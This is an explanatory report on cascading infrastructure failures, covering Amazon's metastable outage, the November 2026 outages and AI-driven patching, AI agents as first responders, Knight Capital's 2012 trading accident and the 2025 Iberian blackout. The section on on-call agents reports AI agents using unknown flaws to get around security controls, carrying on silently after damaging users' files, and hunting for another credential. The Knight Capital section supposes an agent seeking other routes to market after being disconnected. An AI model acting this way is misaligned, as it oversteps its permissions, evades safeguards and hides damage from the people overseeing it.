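The collapse of the lease program was a metastable failure, a term introduced in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). In such a failure, a shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the shock has passed because the failure keeps producing enough extra work to sustain itself. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that the amount of useful work does not recover when the shock disappears. In contrast, a ticket website that slows down from ordinary overload when a popular concert goes on sale recovers once the buyers leave.

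A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a program can renew 100 leases a minute, and a request expires after five minutes, but the program spends as long on an expired request as on a live one. If 400 leases run out together, the last request waits four minutes, so all 400 requests succeed. If 6,000 run out together, the program renews 500 in the first five minutes and the other 5,500 requests expire. A new request for each of those machines joins the queue behind the expired ones. The program needs 55 minutes to get through the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too. It can stay busy forever without renewing another lease, even though nothing is broken any longer.

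Adding more retries makes this worse. Operators can fix it by emptying the queue and letting in no more than 500 requests at a time. The program can then finish the remaining 5,500 in 55 minutes. Amazon's engineers did much the same when they restarted computers and limited incoming work.

Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, Bronson and colleagues found that metastable failures can occur without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. Retrying failed requests and removing machines that fail their health checks are both sensible ways to steady individual components, but the components can still destabilize one another. A team that reviews each component separately may find nothing wrong.

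Network Manager's backlog on 20 October looks more like ordinary overload, which clears as the work gets done, than a metastable failure. The health checks come closer to a metastable failure, because false alarms overloaded the testing system and the resulting delays removed more capacity. However, the network backlog was still contributing to the problem.

Metastable failures make it hard to bound the harm an agent can do. Undoing the agent's action is not enough to end the failure, because it removes only the shock that started it. Past recoveries are also weak evidence that a system will recover from a larger shock. In the example, the program could recover every week for years from the loss of 400 leases without anyone learning that it never recovers from the loss of 6,000. Bronson and colleagues describe these failures as outliers that nothing in the past points to, and as much easier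 to explain afterward than to predict.

Later researchers have been more hopeful about prediction. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from organizations of many sizes, so engineers can learn from more than one company's experience. In May 2025, five months before Amazon's outage, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues published *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, which combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. They demonstrated the method on a simple example, and Amazon hosts the paper on its research site. An engineer still has to suspect a service before modeling it and include the right interactions in the model.

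InfoQ quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who warned against overreacting and put Amazon's availability at 99.84% over the past year and 99.95% over five years. By his figures, Amazon's cloud was down for about 14 hours in the past year and 22 hours in all five. Most of the downtime therefore came in a single year, and the average from the earlier years would have given little idea of how long the next outage could last.

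### What failed in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organizations had outages within days of one another. Many people suspected AI. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, collected the explanations the organizations gave at the time.

| Organization | Date | What failed | First public explanation |
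|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | A months-old bug, more traffic and less server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Aircraft communications and radar data | A flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Some banking services | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
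| United Airlines | 16 November | Applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Its internal network for classified information | A technical problem, with no cause specified |

The most detailed account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the outage to a latent defect in the version of Windows that runs on the gateway servers for its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three at once. With the defect, servers stopped responding, and the service automatically sent their traffic to the servers that were still working.

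A July update introduced the defect, according to the preliminary report, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Testing missed it because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker ones. On 12 November, nearly 14% of capacity was out of service. At the low point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they restarted. Because the defect was more than three months old, Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a recent change could not quickly remove it, and engineers had to write a new update. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives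 the duration as almost 24 hours.

As at Amazon, the failure spread through a mechanism designed to keep the service running. Redirecting traffic to healthy servers works well when a few servers fail independently. Here, every server had the same defect and extra traffic triggered it, so each redirection overloaded the next server, turning a common-cause weakness into a cascade.

The FAA outage began with a person installing a router, according to testimony by the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, summarized in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fiber-optic line that kept the router from configuring itself properly. According to Bedford, the technician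 forced the change through. The resulting "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line flooded the network and shut it down. The FAA stopped flights across the country, and Deutscher counts more than 12,000 cancellations, which repairing the network could not reverse.

L3Harris instead says that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fiber made the problem worse. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) notes that the agency's finding is still preliminary. On either account, work at one remote site could disable a national network through a connection that the people in charge had not expected to matter. Bedford told Congress he was surprised by this, according to Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026).

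### Did AI cause the November outages?

Nobody has shown that an AI agent or an AI-assisted attack caused any of these outages. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Another explanation is that AI contributed indirectly. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, so organizations are rushing to install patches before attackers can use the same flaws, and some patches break things. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The cybersecurity specialist Cliff Steinhauer told Forlini that there are too many updates to test them all fully while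 attackers can exploit the known flaws.

The evidence for this account is strongest for the bank outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to both the bank outages and the NSA's. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later said publicly that real-time AI security patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan was in a position to know about his own bank, but neither statement identifies a particular patch or what it broke. JPMorgan had blamed only an internal bug. A bad patch can introduce such a bug, so the two explanations could both be true.

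Much of the press coverage relied on weaker evidence. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, repeated a Washington Sun story that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress AI-driven patches caused the outages. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that the story rested on three anonymous sources and that official explanations contradicted it. It rated two of the story's claims unproven and one misleading. Moynihan's statement six days later strengthens the case for the banks but does not establish what anyone told Congress.

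Microsoft traced its outage to a July update that had run without trouble for months, and the FAA's outage began with a hardware installation. These were the two largest outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said of the recent outages in general that companies were patching on a "much larger scale", but that explanation does not fit either of these two well. The details published by Microsoft and the FAA are better evidence about their own outages than his general remark.

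The cluster may also be partly coincidence. Walker cites figures from Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports from users. It received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures have happened for decades.

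### A link that no map would show

If rushed patching did cause the bank and NSA outages, they share a common cause. The link is looser than with the burst pipe in Rome, because no single event disabled every system and the pressure to patch quickly only made each organization more likely to break something in the same few weeks. A dependency map would not show this common cause. The NSA's classified network doesn't need Bank of America to work, so a correct map has no arrow between them, and an engineer who had verified the whole map could still be surprised when both failed.

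The effect on a bound can be large. Suppose each of three banks has a serious outage in 2% of weeks. If the outages are independent, all three banks fail in the same week about once in 125,000 weeks. Now suppose one week in 25 is a patching rush, each bank has a 50% chance of an outage in a rush week, and outages never happen in other weeks. Each bank still fails in 2% of weeks, but all three fail together once in 200 weeks. The numbers are invented and the second case is extreme, but each bank's records would look the same in both cases.

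Slower patching is not clearly safer, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is patched. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of flaws to fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, pointed out to Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Any dependency the recommendation leaves out is therefore undeclared to that person.

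### Should AI agents respond to outages first?

Companies usually keep an engineer on call, and an automatic alert can wake them when something breaks. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should take over as first responders. He discloses that he is building a company based on this idea.

Teams set alerts to ignore small signs of trouble, such as a 3% slowdown or a slightly unusual queue, because they don't want to wake an engineer for each one. Tane argues that an agent could investigate them all. It could test several explanations at once, fix what it can, and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. It could also check each proposed change for possible harm before anyone installs it. Tane adds that agents now write much of the software, and that teams can't keep up if people have to diagnose every failure by hand.

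Agents already do some of this work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's automated builds and tests fail. One evening about 44 tests were not running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. This account comes from the company that sells Claude, and a missing test is much less dangerous than a failing live service. It is evidence that agents can diagnose faults, but not that they can safely repair a cloud region.

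Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully but worries about the one they can't. In his scenario, the agents make a complex problem worse while trying to fix it, and engineers join only after several attempts have failed. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still acting. Hochstein doubts that better models will remove this risk, because more capable agents may be harder to predict. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls and finish their work, a step that a human colleague would have considered unreasonable.

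They disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize when it can't handle a problem. Tane's plan depends on the agent calling for help at the right time, but so far agents that damaged users' files have often carried on as if nothing had happened. Tane also says that agents need access to a single graph of how everything in the system connects. On 19 October, even a careful dependency map like this might have left out the link between Redshift customers worldwide and a login service in Virginia.

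Amazon's outage partly supports both of them. Engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the failure to DNS, and an agent reading every log might have done it sooner. But the engineers also had to switch off automatic failover because it was removing working machines, a simple version of the conflict Hochstein fears. An agent that retried after the lease failures would have added to the queue. If thousands of customers had had agents on call that night, and all of them had kept requesting new servers, the agents could have become a common cause of further overload.

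Tane's advice for getting started avoids most of this danger. He suggests giving an agent read access to the logs and measurements behind one noisy alert, having it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. For code fixes, he wants the agent to submit a proposed change with its evidence for an engineer to accept or reject. Under those limits, an agent could have reported the empty DynamoDB record before 12:38, but it could not have restarted a server or added requests to the lease queue.

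## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012

After an outage like Amazon's, engineers can restart servers and work through the backlog. A firm that trades by mistake has fewer options, because every trade has another party who may act on it immediately. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the US stock trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI. Engineers tried to fix the problem by restoring the previous version, which made it worse.

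The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC wrote it to settle charges that Knight had broken a rule on risk controls, and Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The engineer John Allspaw, in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), warns against treating the document as an explanation. The SEC's job was to show where Knight had departed from the rules, and the document leaves out how the work looked to the people doing it. This makes it much better evidence of what the software did than of what the engineers were thinking.

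### The router and the reused flag

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, much of it for retail brokers. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might buy 300 in one place and 700 in another.

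The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start a new program for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code for it. To mark orders for the program, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The new code was supposed to replace the Power Peg code, so that the flag would only mark orders for the new program.

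Power Peg had also stopped working properly. It relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and ended the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on, but nobody switched it on for seven years.

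From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The router now had an undeclared dependency, because it handled a flagged order correctly only if one of the seven updated servers received it.

### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails concerned orders for pre-market trading, not the orders that later caused the losses.

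Nobody acted on the emails, either at the time or later while diagnosing the problem. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The wording may also have made the emails seem less urgent, because they said that a function Knight had retired nine years earlier was disabled.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by including these emails in its monitoring. Allspaw replies that people can find missed warning signs after any outage. He asks whether Knight's staff had seen such emails before and had any reason to trust them, which the SEC didn't address in its findings. Tane wants AI agents to investigate minor signals like these emails. An agent with access to the router's code and servers would have had almost an hour and a half to search for "Power Peg" and find the server that still had it.

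### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, these orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without counting the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is an average of about 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 trades per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought, so it had to buy shares to cover those sales. Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

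The unwanted positions collected in an account whose $2 million limit should have raised the alarm, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The firm's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Anyone who used the $2 million limit to bound Knight's losses would have wrongly assumed that something enforced it.

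When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by accidentally using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

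Allspaw thinks judgments like these rely heavily on hindsight. A reader signing as JC disagreed in the comments on Kitchen Soap, pointing out that since 2010 the SEC had required controls at the point where orders enter the market. Allspaw answered that the rule asked for "appropriate" limits and let each firm decide what those were. That is true, but JC has the stronger argument about this accident, because a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault even if nobody at Knight remembered Power Peg.

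### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers reverted to the old code, which still contained Power Peg, and new flagged orders activated it there too. If the flagged orders were split evenly among the eight servers, this change would have raised the share reaching Power Peg from one-eighth to 100%.

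| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Normal routing | Power Peg sends orders without stopping |
| New code | Normal routing | Correct handling under the NYSE program |

Going back to the last version that worked is a standard response when trouble starts just after a software change, and Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that Knight's engineers did so. The SEC did not record their reasons, but the repair makes sense only if they believed the old version would behave as it had the week before. It had behaved well then because no orders were switching Power Peg on. By 1 August flagged orders were arriving, and removing the new code did not stop them. The engineers had therefore given seven healthy servers the same combination of old code and flagged orders that was failing on the eighth.

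Disconnecting the router first would have made the rollback much safer, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. According to INSEAD Knowledge, officials on the NYSE trading floor noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source. Knight told clients to send their orders elsewhere. That would have reduced the number of new orders, but Power Peg could have kept trading on those it already had.

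Critics attacked Knight for not stopping soon enough, but stopping is also expensive and can draw criticism. In July 2015 the NYSE found a fault in its own systems and halted trading for hours. Allspaw (2019) recalls that he and three colleagues wrote to the New York Times to praise the decision, but the newspaper instead ran a piece that treated the halt as unnecessary.

Closing the whole firm for a day would have cost Knight less than half as much as one more minute of trading with the faulty router. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gives the firm's revenue for the previous quarter as $289 million, or roughly $4.6 million per trading day, while the router cost about $10 million a minute. But nobody watching the delayed monitoring tool could have known the exact figures.

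### Why the trades stood

US share trades in 2012 normally settled three business days later, when the buyer paid and the seller delivered the shares. After Knight stopped the router, there was still time to cancel its trades before any money or shares changed hands. But the market's rules, which protect the other parties to the trades, prevented this.

Suppose a dealer sold Knight 1,000 shares that morning and immediately bought 1,000 elsewhere to replace them. If the exchange canceled only the sale to Knight, the dealer would be left with 1,000 extra shares, perhaps while their price was falling. To avoid that, the exchange would also have to cancel the dealer's purchase, and then whatever the seller in that purchase had done next. Other parties might already have relied on any of Knight's trades in this way. Randell described the same domino effect in computer programs, but here each step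 would involve a different firm.

Exchanges do cancel some obvious mistakes. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. They chose that figure afterward, which added to the confusion. Later that year the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds, measured from a reference price such as the last sale. Outside cases where an exchange had already paused trading in a stock, they worked as follows:

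- For an error in fewer than five stocks, the price had to be at least 10% off for shares up to $25, 5% for shares from $25 to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones.
- For 5 to 19 stocks, it had to be at least 10% off.
- For 20 or more stocks, it had to be at least 30% off.

A separate provision covered only malfunctions in an exchange's own systems. Several firms that commented on the proposal worried about traders in the position of the dealer above, and wanted exchanges to correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of canceling it.

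These rules suited Knight's accident badly. The threshold was higher for errors that affected more stocks, so Knight, which had traded in 154, faced the 30% threshold. The test was also based on price, but Knight's main problem was quantity, because it had bought and sold enormous numbers of shares at prices that were often only slightly wrong.

The NYSE reviewed trades in 140 stocks and canceled some in six of them. KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's notice, which covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that all trades in the other stocks stood. The most extreme case was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and reached $14.76. According to Mondo Visione,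 the exchange canceled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more. A sale at $4.67 therefore stood, though the price was a third above the previous close.

Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because "by any definition this was an error", according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Canceling the trades would have moved part of the loss to people who had done nothing wrong, although some of them had made a windfall from Knight's mistake.

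Knight could only make compensating transactions, selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Popper writes that the losses appeared to come from selling shares back at lower prices after Knight's own buying had pushed prices up. Knight first put the cost at $440 million and later at $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions and threatened the firm's survival. A group of financial companies rescued it within days, and it merged with one of them, Getco, the following year.

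Trades have become harder to undo since then. The SEC cut the settlement period from three business days to two, and since 28 May 2024 it has been one, according to DTCC, the company that handles settlement. DTCC's clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. The guarantee used to begin at midnight on the day after the trade, but A-Team Insight's *NSCC Goes Live with 24×5 Clearing* reports that it now applies immediately. Exchanges now also set price bands during regular hours, and trades inside the bands stand with few exceptions (TXSE, 2026). The bands are meant to prevent trades at extreme prices like Wizzard's, but they offer much less protection to a firm that buys millions of unwanted shares at ordinary prices.

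### What carries over to an AI agent

A coding agent could easily make the technician's mistake. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of work by such agents, cites Knight as a precedent because the fault connected two features across seven years. Understanding it required examining both the old code and what was installed on the servers. An agent that read only the new source files would have seen no trace of Power Peg and had no reason to suspect the eighth server.

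The limits on cancellation would also apply to trades placed by an agent, since the exchange's test depends on the price, not on who or what made the mistake. Rolling back would be dangerous with agents too. A firm that has trouble after replacing an agent's model may want to restore the earlier one, but that model's good record came from the tools, instructions and market conditions it had at the time.

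Diagnosing a similar failure by an AI agent would be different. Power Peg treated every flagged order the same way, so an engineer who found the right lines of code could explain all 4 million trades. An AI agent may respond differently to the same order on two occasions, and there may be no faulty line to find. Some trading systems already devise their own strategies. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) describe a machine-learning system at Tyler Capital, a London firm, that has done so since 2014, although they found that most trading algorithms still followed human instructions. However, an agent might detect that it had already bought enough shares, which Power Peg could not do.

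An agent could also be harder to stop. Disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the unwanted trading because Power Peg could not look for another way to reach the market. An agent might look for one, as the agent at PocketOS looked for another credential when its own didn't work. The trading firms that Min and Borch interviewed typically had a "kill switch" that immediately cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. A kill switch for an agent would also have to cut off every account and credential the agent could use, and it would not reverse trades already made.

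## Grid failures spread by protection settings: Iberia 2025 and Virginia 2024

Disconnecting Knight's router would have stopped its losses, but disconnecting equipment on a power grid can spread the failure. On 28 April 2025, automatic devices in Spain disconnected one group of power plants after another to protect them from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants that remained. Less than half a minute after the first large disconnection, nearly 60 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. The devices followed fixed settings and used no AI, but many of those settings were not what the grid's operator had assumed.

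### Voltage, reactive power and the N-1 rule

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission network runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and equipment connected to it works properly only within a band around that value. High voltage can destroy equipment, so a power plant has a *relay*, a device that measures the voltage and disconnects the plant if the voltage stays above a chosen setting for a chosen time, which may be a fraction of a second.

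Voltage depends heavily on *reactive power*. The current in a grid reverses direction many times a second, and reactive power is the part of the power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Some equipment produces it and some absorbs it. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (MVAr) and useful power in megawatts (MW).

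A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power whenever it is switched on, and it absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. For example, a line that produces 100 MVAr and absorbs 80 at full load has a surplus of 20. At half the current it absorbs only 20, so the surplus is 80. A surplus raises voltage, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

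Some generators counter this with dynamic voltage control, automatically adjusting their reactive power to the voltage they measure. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain staff had to switch these manually. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant cuts its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, and the voltage rises.

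Operators plan for failures with the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working after it loses any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. According to *Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (2026), the rule requires voltage to return quickly to its normal range after any single loss.

### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

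ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, led by two people from operators it had not affected. The panel's press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attribute the blackout to a combination of factors. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, gives more detail about its control room in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), but it was also defending its own conduct.

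At 12:03, voltages and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second. This lasted almost five minutes, and at some substations the voltage moved by up to 30 kV. Red Eléctrica traced the swings to a solar plant in Badajoz province, probably to a fault in its internal controls. At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, with one swing every five seconds. Oscillations of this kind can appear across the whole European grid.

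The operators responded with measures they had agreed in advance with their French counterparts. They connected more transmission lines, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), and reduced exports to France. They also cut exports to Portugal and fixed the flow on a direct-current link to France. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose. The new lines produced reactive power, and the lower exports reduced the current on other lines. Much of the drop in output was at southern solar plants with a fixed power factor, which then absorbed less reactive power. The operators had also disconnected shunt reactors because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.

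Each of these steps was easy to reverse on its own. A controller can disconnect a line or reconnect a reactor in minutes. As the voltage rose, the control room began reconnecting reactors at 12:22. It also asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

### Twenty seconds of disconnections

At 12:30 the voltage was still within Spain's limits of 375 to 435 kV. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption, assuming a typical power factor. Only 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest before the relays began to act.

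| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

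The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so their disconnection removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction before it. The voltage in Granada had been 417.9 kV. By 12:33:16, the voltage on the main network had reached 435.4 kV, according to *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026). This triggered relays in Badajoz, where plants had also been absorbing reactive power, and in five provinces a second later.

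High voltage disconnected small solar installations on homes and businesses, so those buildings drew more power from the main grid. This left less power to flow toward the borders. Some long lines therefore carried less current and produced a larger surplus of reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

The voltage was already rising before the Granada disconnection, so some of the later plants might have disconnected anyway, with that rise as a common cause. But the feedback alone can spread a failure to many plants. In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) simulated the disconnection of one large customer on a standard test grid. The voltage jumped at one plant, its relay disconnected it after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants then disconnected.

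### Why load shedding could not help

The generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second in Europe. If the grid loses generation, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic load shedding then disconnects some customers until demand matches supply again, so that the rest keep their power.

Spain and Portugal both shed load on 28 April 2025, but load shedding is designed for a shortage of power, and high voltage caused this cascade. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. The Spanish government's investigation concluded that load shedding may have added to the surge, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Amazon's automatic failover was another safeguard that responded to the wrong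 problem when it removed working servers.

The panel rejected some commentators' claim that solar power caused the blackout by reducing the grid's inertia. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

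Fast, automatic voltage control could have worked. Albustami and Taha, citing the panel's findings, report that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The renewable plants had suitable equipment, but nobody had required them to use it. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

Albustami and colleagues estimated how much fast control a grid would need to keep plants connected. Across 108 simulated events on four grids, relays disconnected plants 1,363 times without intervention. With the right early corrections, none disconnected within the two seconds simulated. In the 39-node test grid, 48 MVAr of extra reactive power absorption brought the first plant's voltage down 28 milliseconds before its relay would have acted. But some relays act faster than any available control can respond, so their plants need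 protection before the event, such as a longer relay delay. The results assume that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops below their setting. If a relay resets only after the voltage drops another 2%, preventing a disconnection can take much more absorption.

### What the operator could not see

The rule linking high voltage to disconnection was no secret, but the operator lacked three facts that determined when it would apply.

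The first was the relay settings, many of which departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, according to the panel. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules, and that some relays acted instantly on a voltage measured away from the point where the plant joined the grid. Even compliant settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its network to run at up to 435 kV and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*).

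Where voltage is measured matters because a transformer stands between the network and the plant. Suppose an engineer sets the transformer so that the plant has its normal voltage when the network is at 385 kV. If the network rises to 425 kV before anyone readjusts the transformer, the plant's voltage will be about 10.4% above normal. A relay set to trip at 10% above normal will disconnect the plant, even though an operator watching the network will see a voltage 10 kV below the limit.

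There had been a warning of this about an hour and a half earlier. Shortly after 11:00, the voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kV within five minutes, and transformers serving the railways disconnected at two sites in Zaragoza, although the network voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica later inferred that the owner had not adjusted the transformers quickly enough, and called the episode a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere.

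The operator also could not see the output of generators smaller than 1 MW. After the second oscillation, it measured an unexplained rise in demand of about 845 MW, which looked like customers using more electricity. It later attributed nearly 700 MW of the rise to small installations that had disconnected or reduced their output.

Finally, Red Eléctrica assumed that conventional plants would absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. It says they did not. The panel found that some plants had diverged from the requirement but left open whether they had exemptions. The rules didn't specify how fast plants had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. Others fault Red Eléctrica's planning. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that a generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it. That left the fewest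 voltage-controlling units scheduled on any recorded day of 2025.

Plant owners could have looked up their own relay settings, and equipment makers had data on small solar installations. These dependencies were undeclared because the information had not reached the control room. Albustami and Taha recount that even afterward, the panel received incomplete and inconsistent data from distributors and generators and had to ask for more records.

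### Was the grid N-1 secure?

Digital Substation reports that the grid was N-1 secure that morning, according to all the operators' coordination calculations. Red Eléctrica maintains that conditions at noon fully complied with its procedures and that what followed went far beyond the N-1 rule.

The first claim may well be true of the calculations, but they described conditions in the morning, and by 12:32 the operators had added lines, disconnected reactors and cut exports. The usual calculations also cover less than the rule does. They remove one element at a time and check whether the flows and voltages on the transmission network settle within limits. Albustami and Taha point out that such checks leave out the relays inside plants, so a calculation could show an acceptable 425 kV even though the plant in the transformer example would disconnect.

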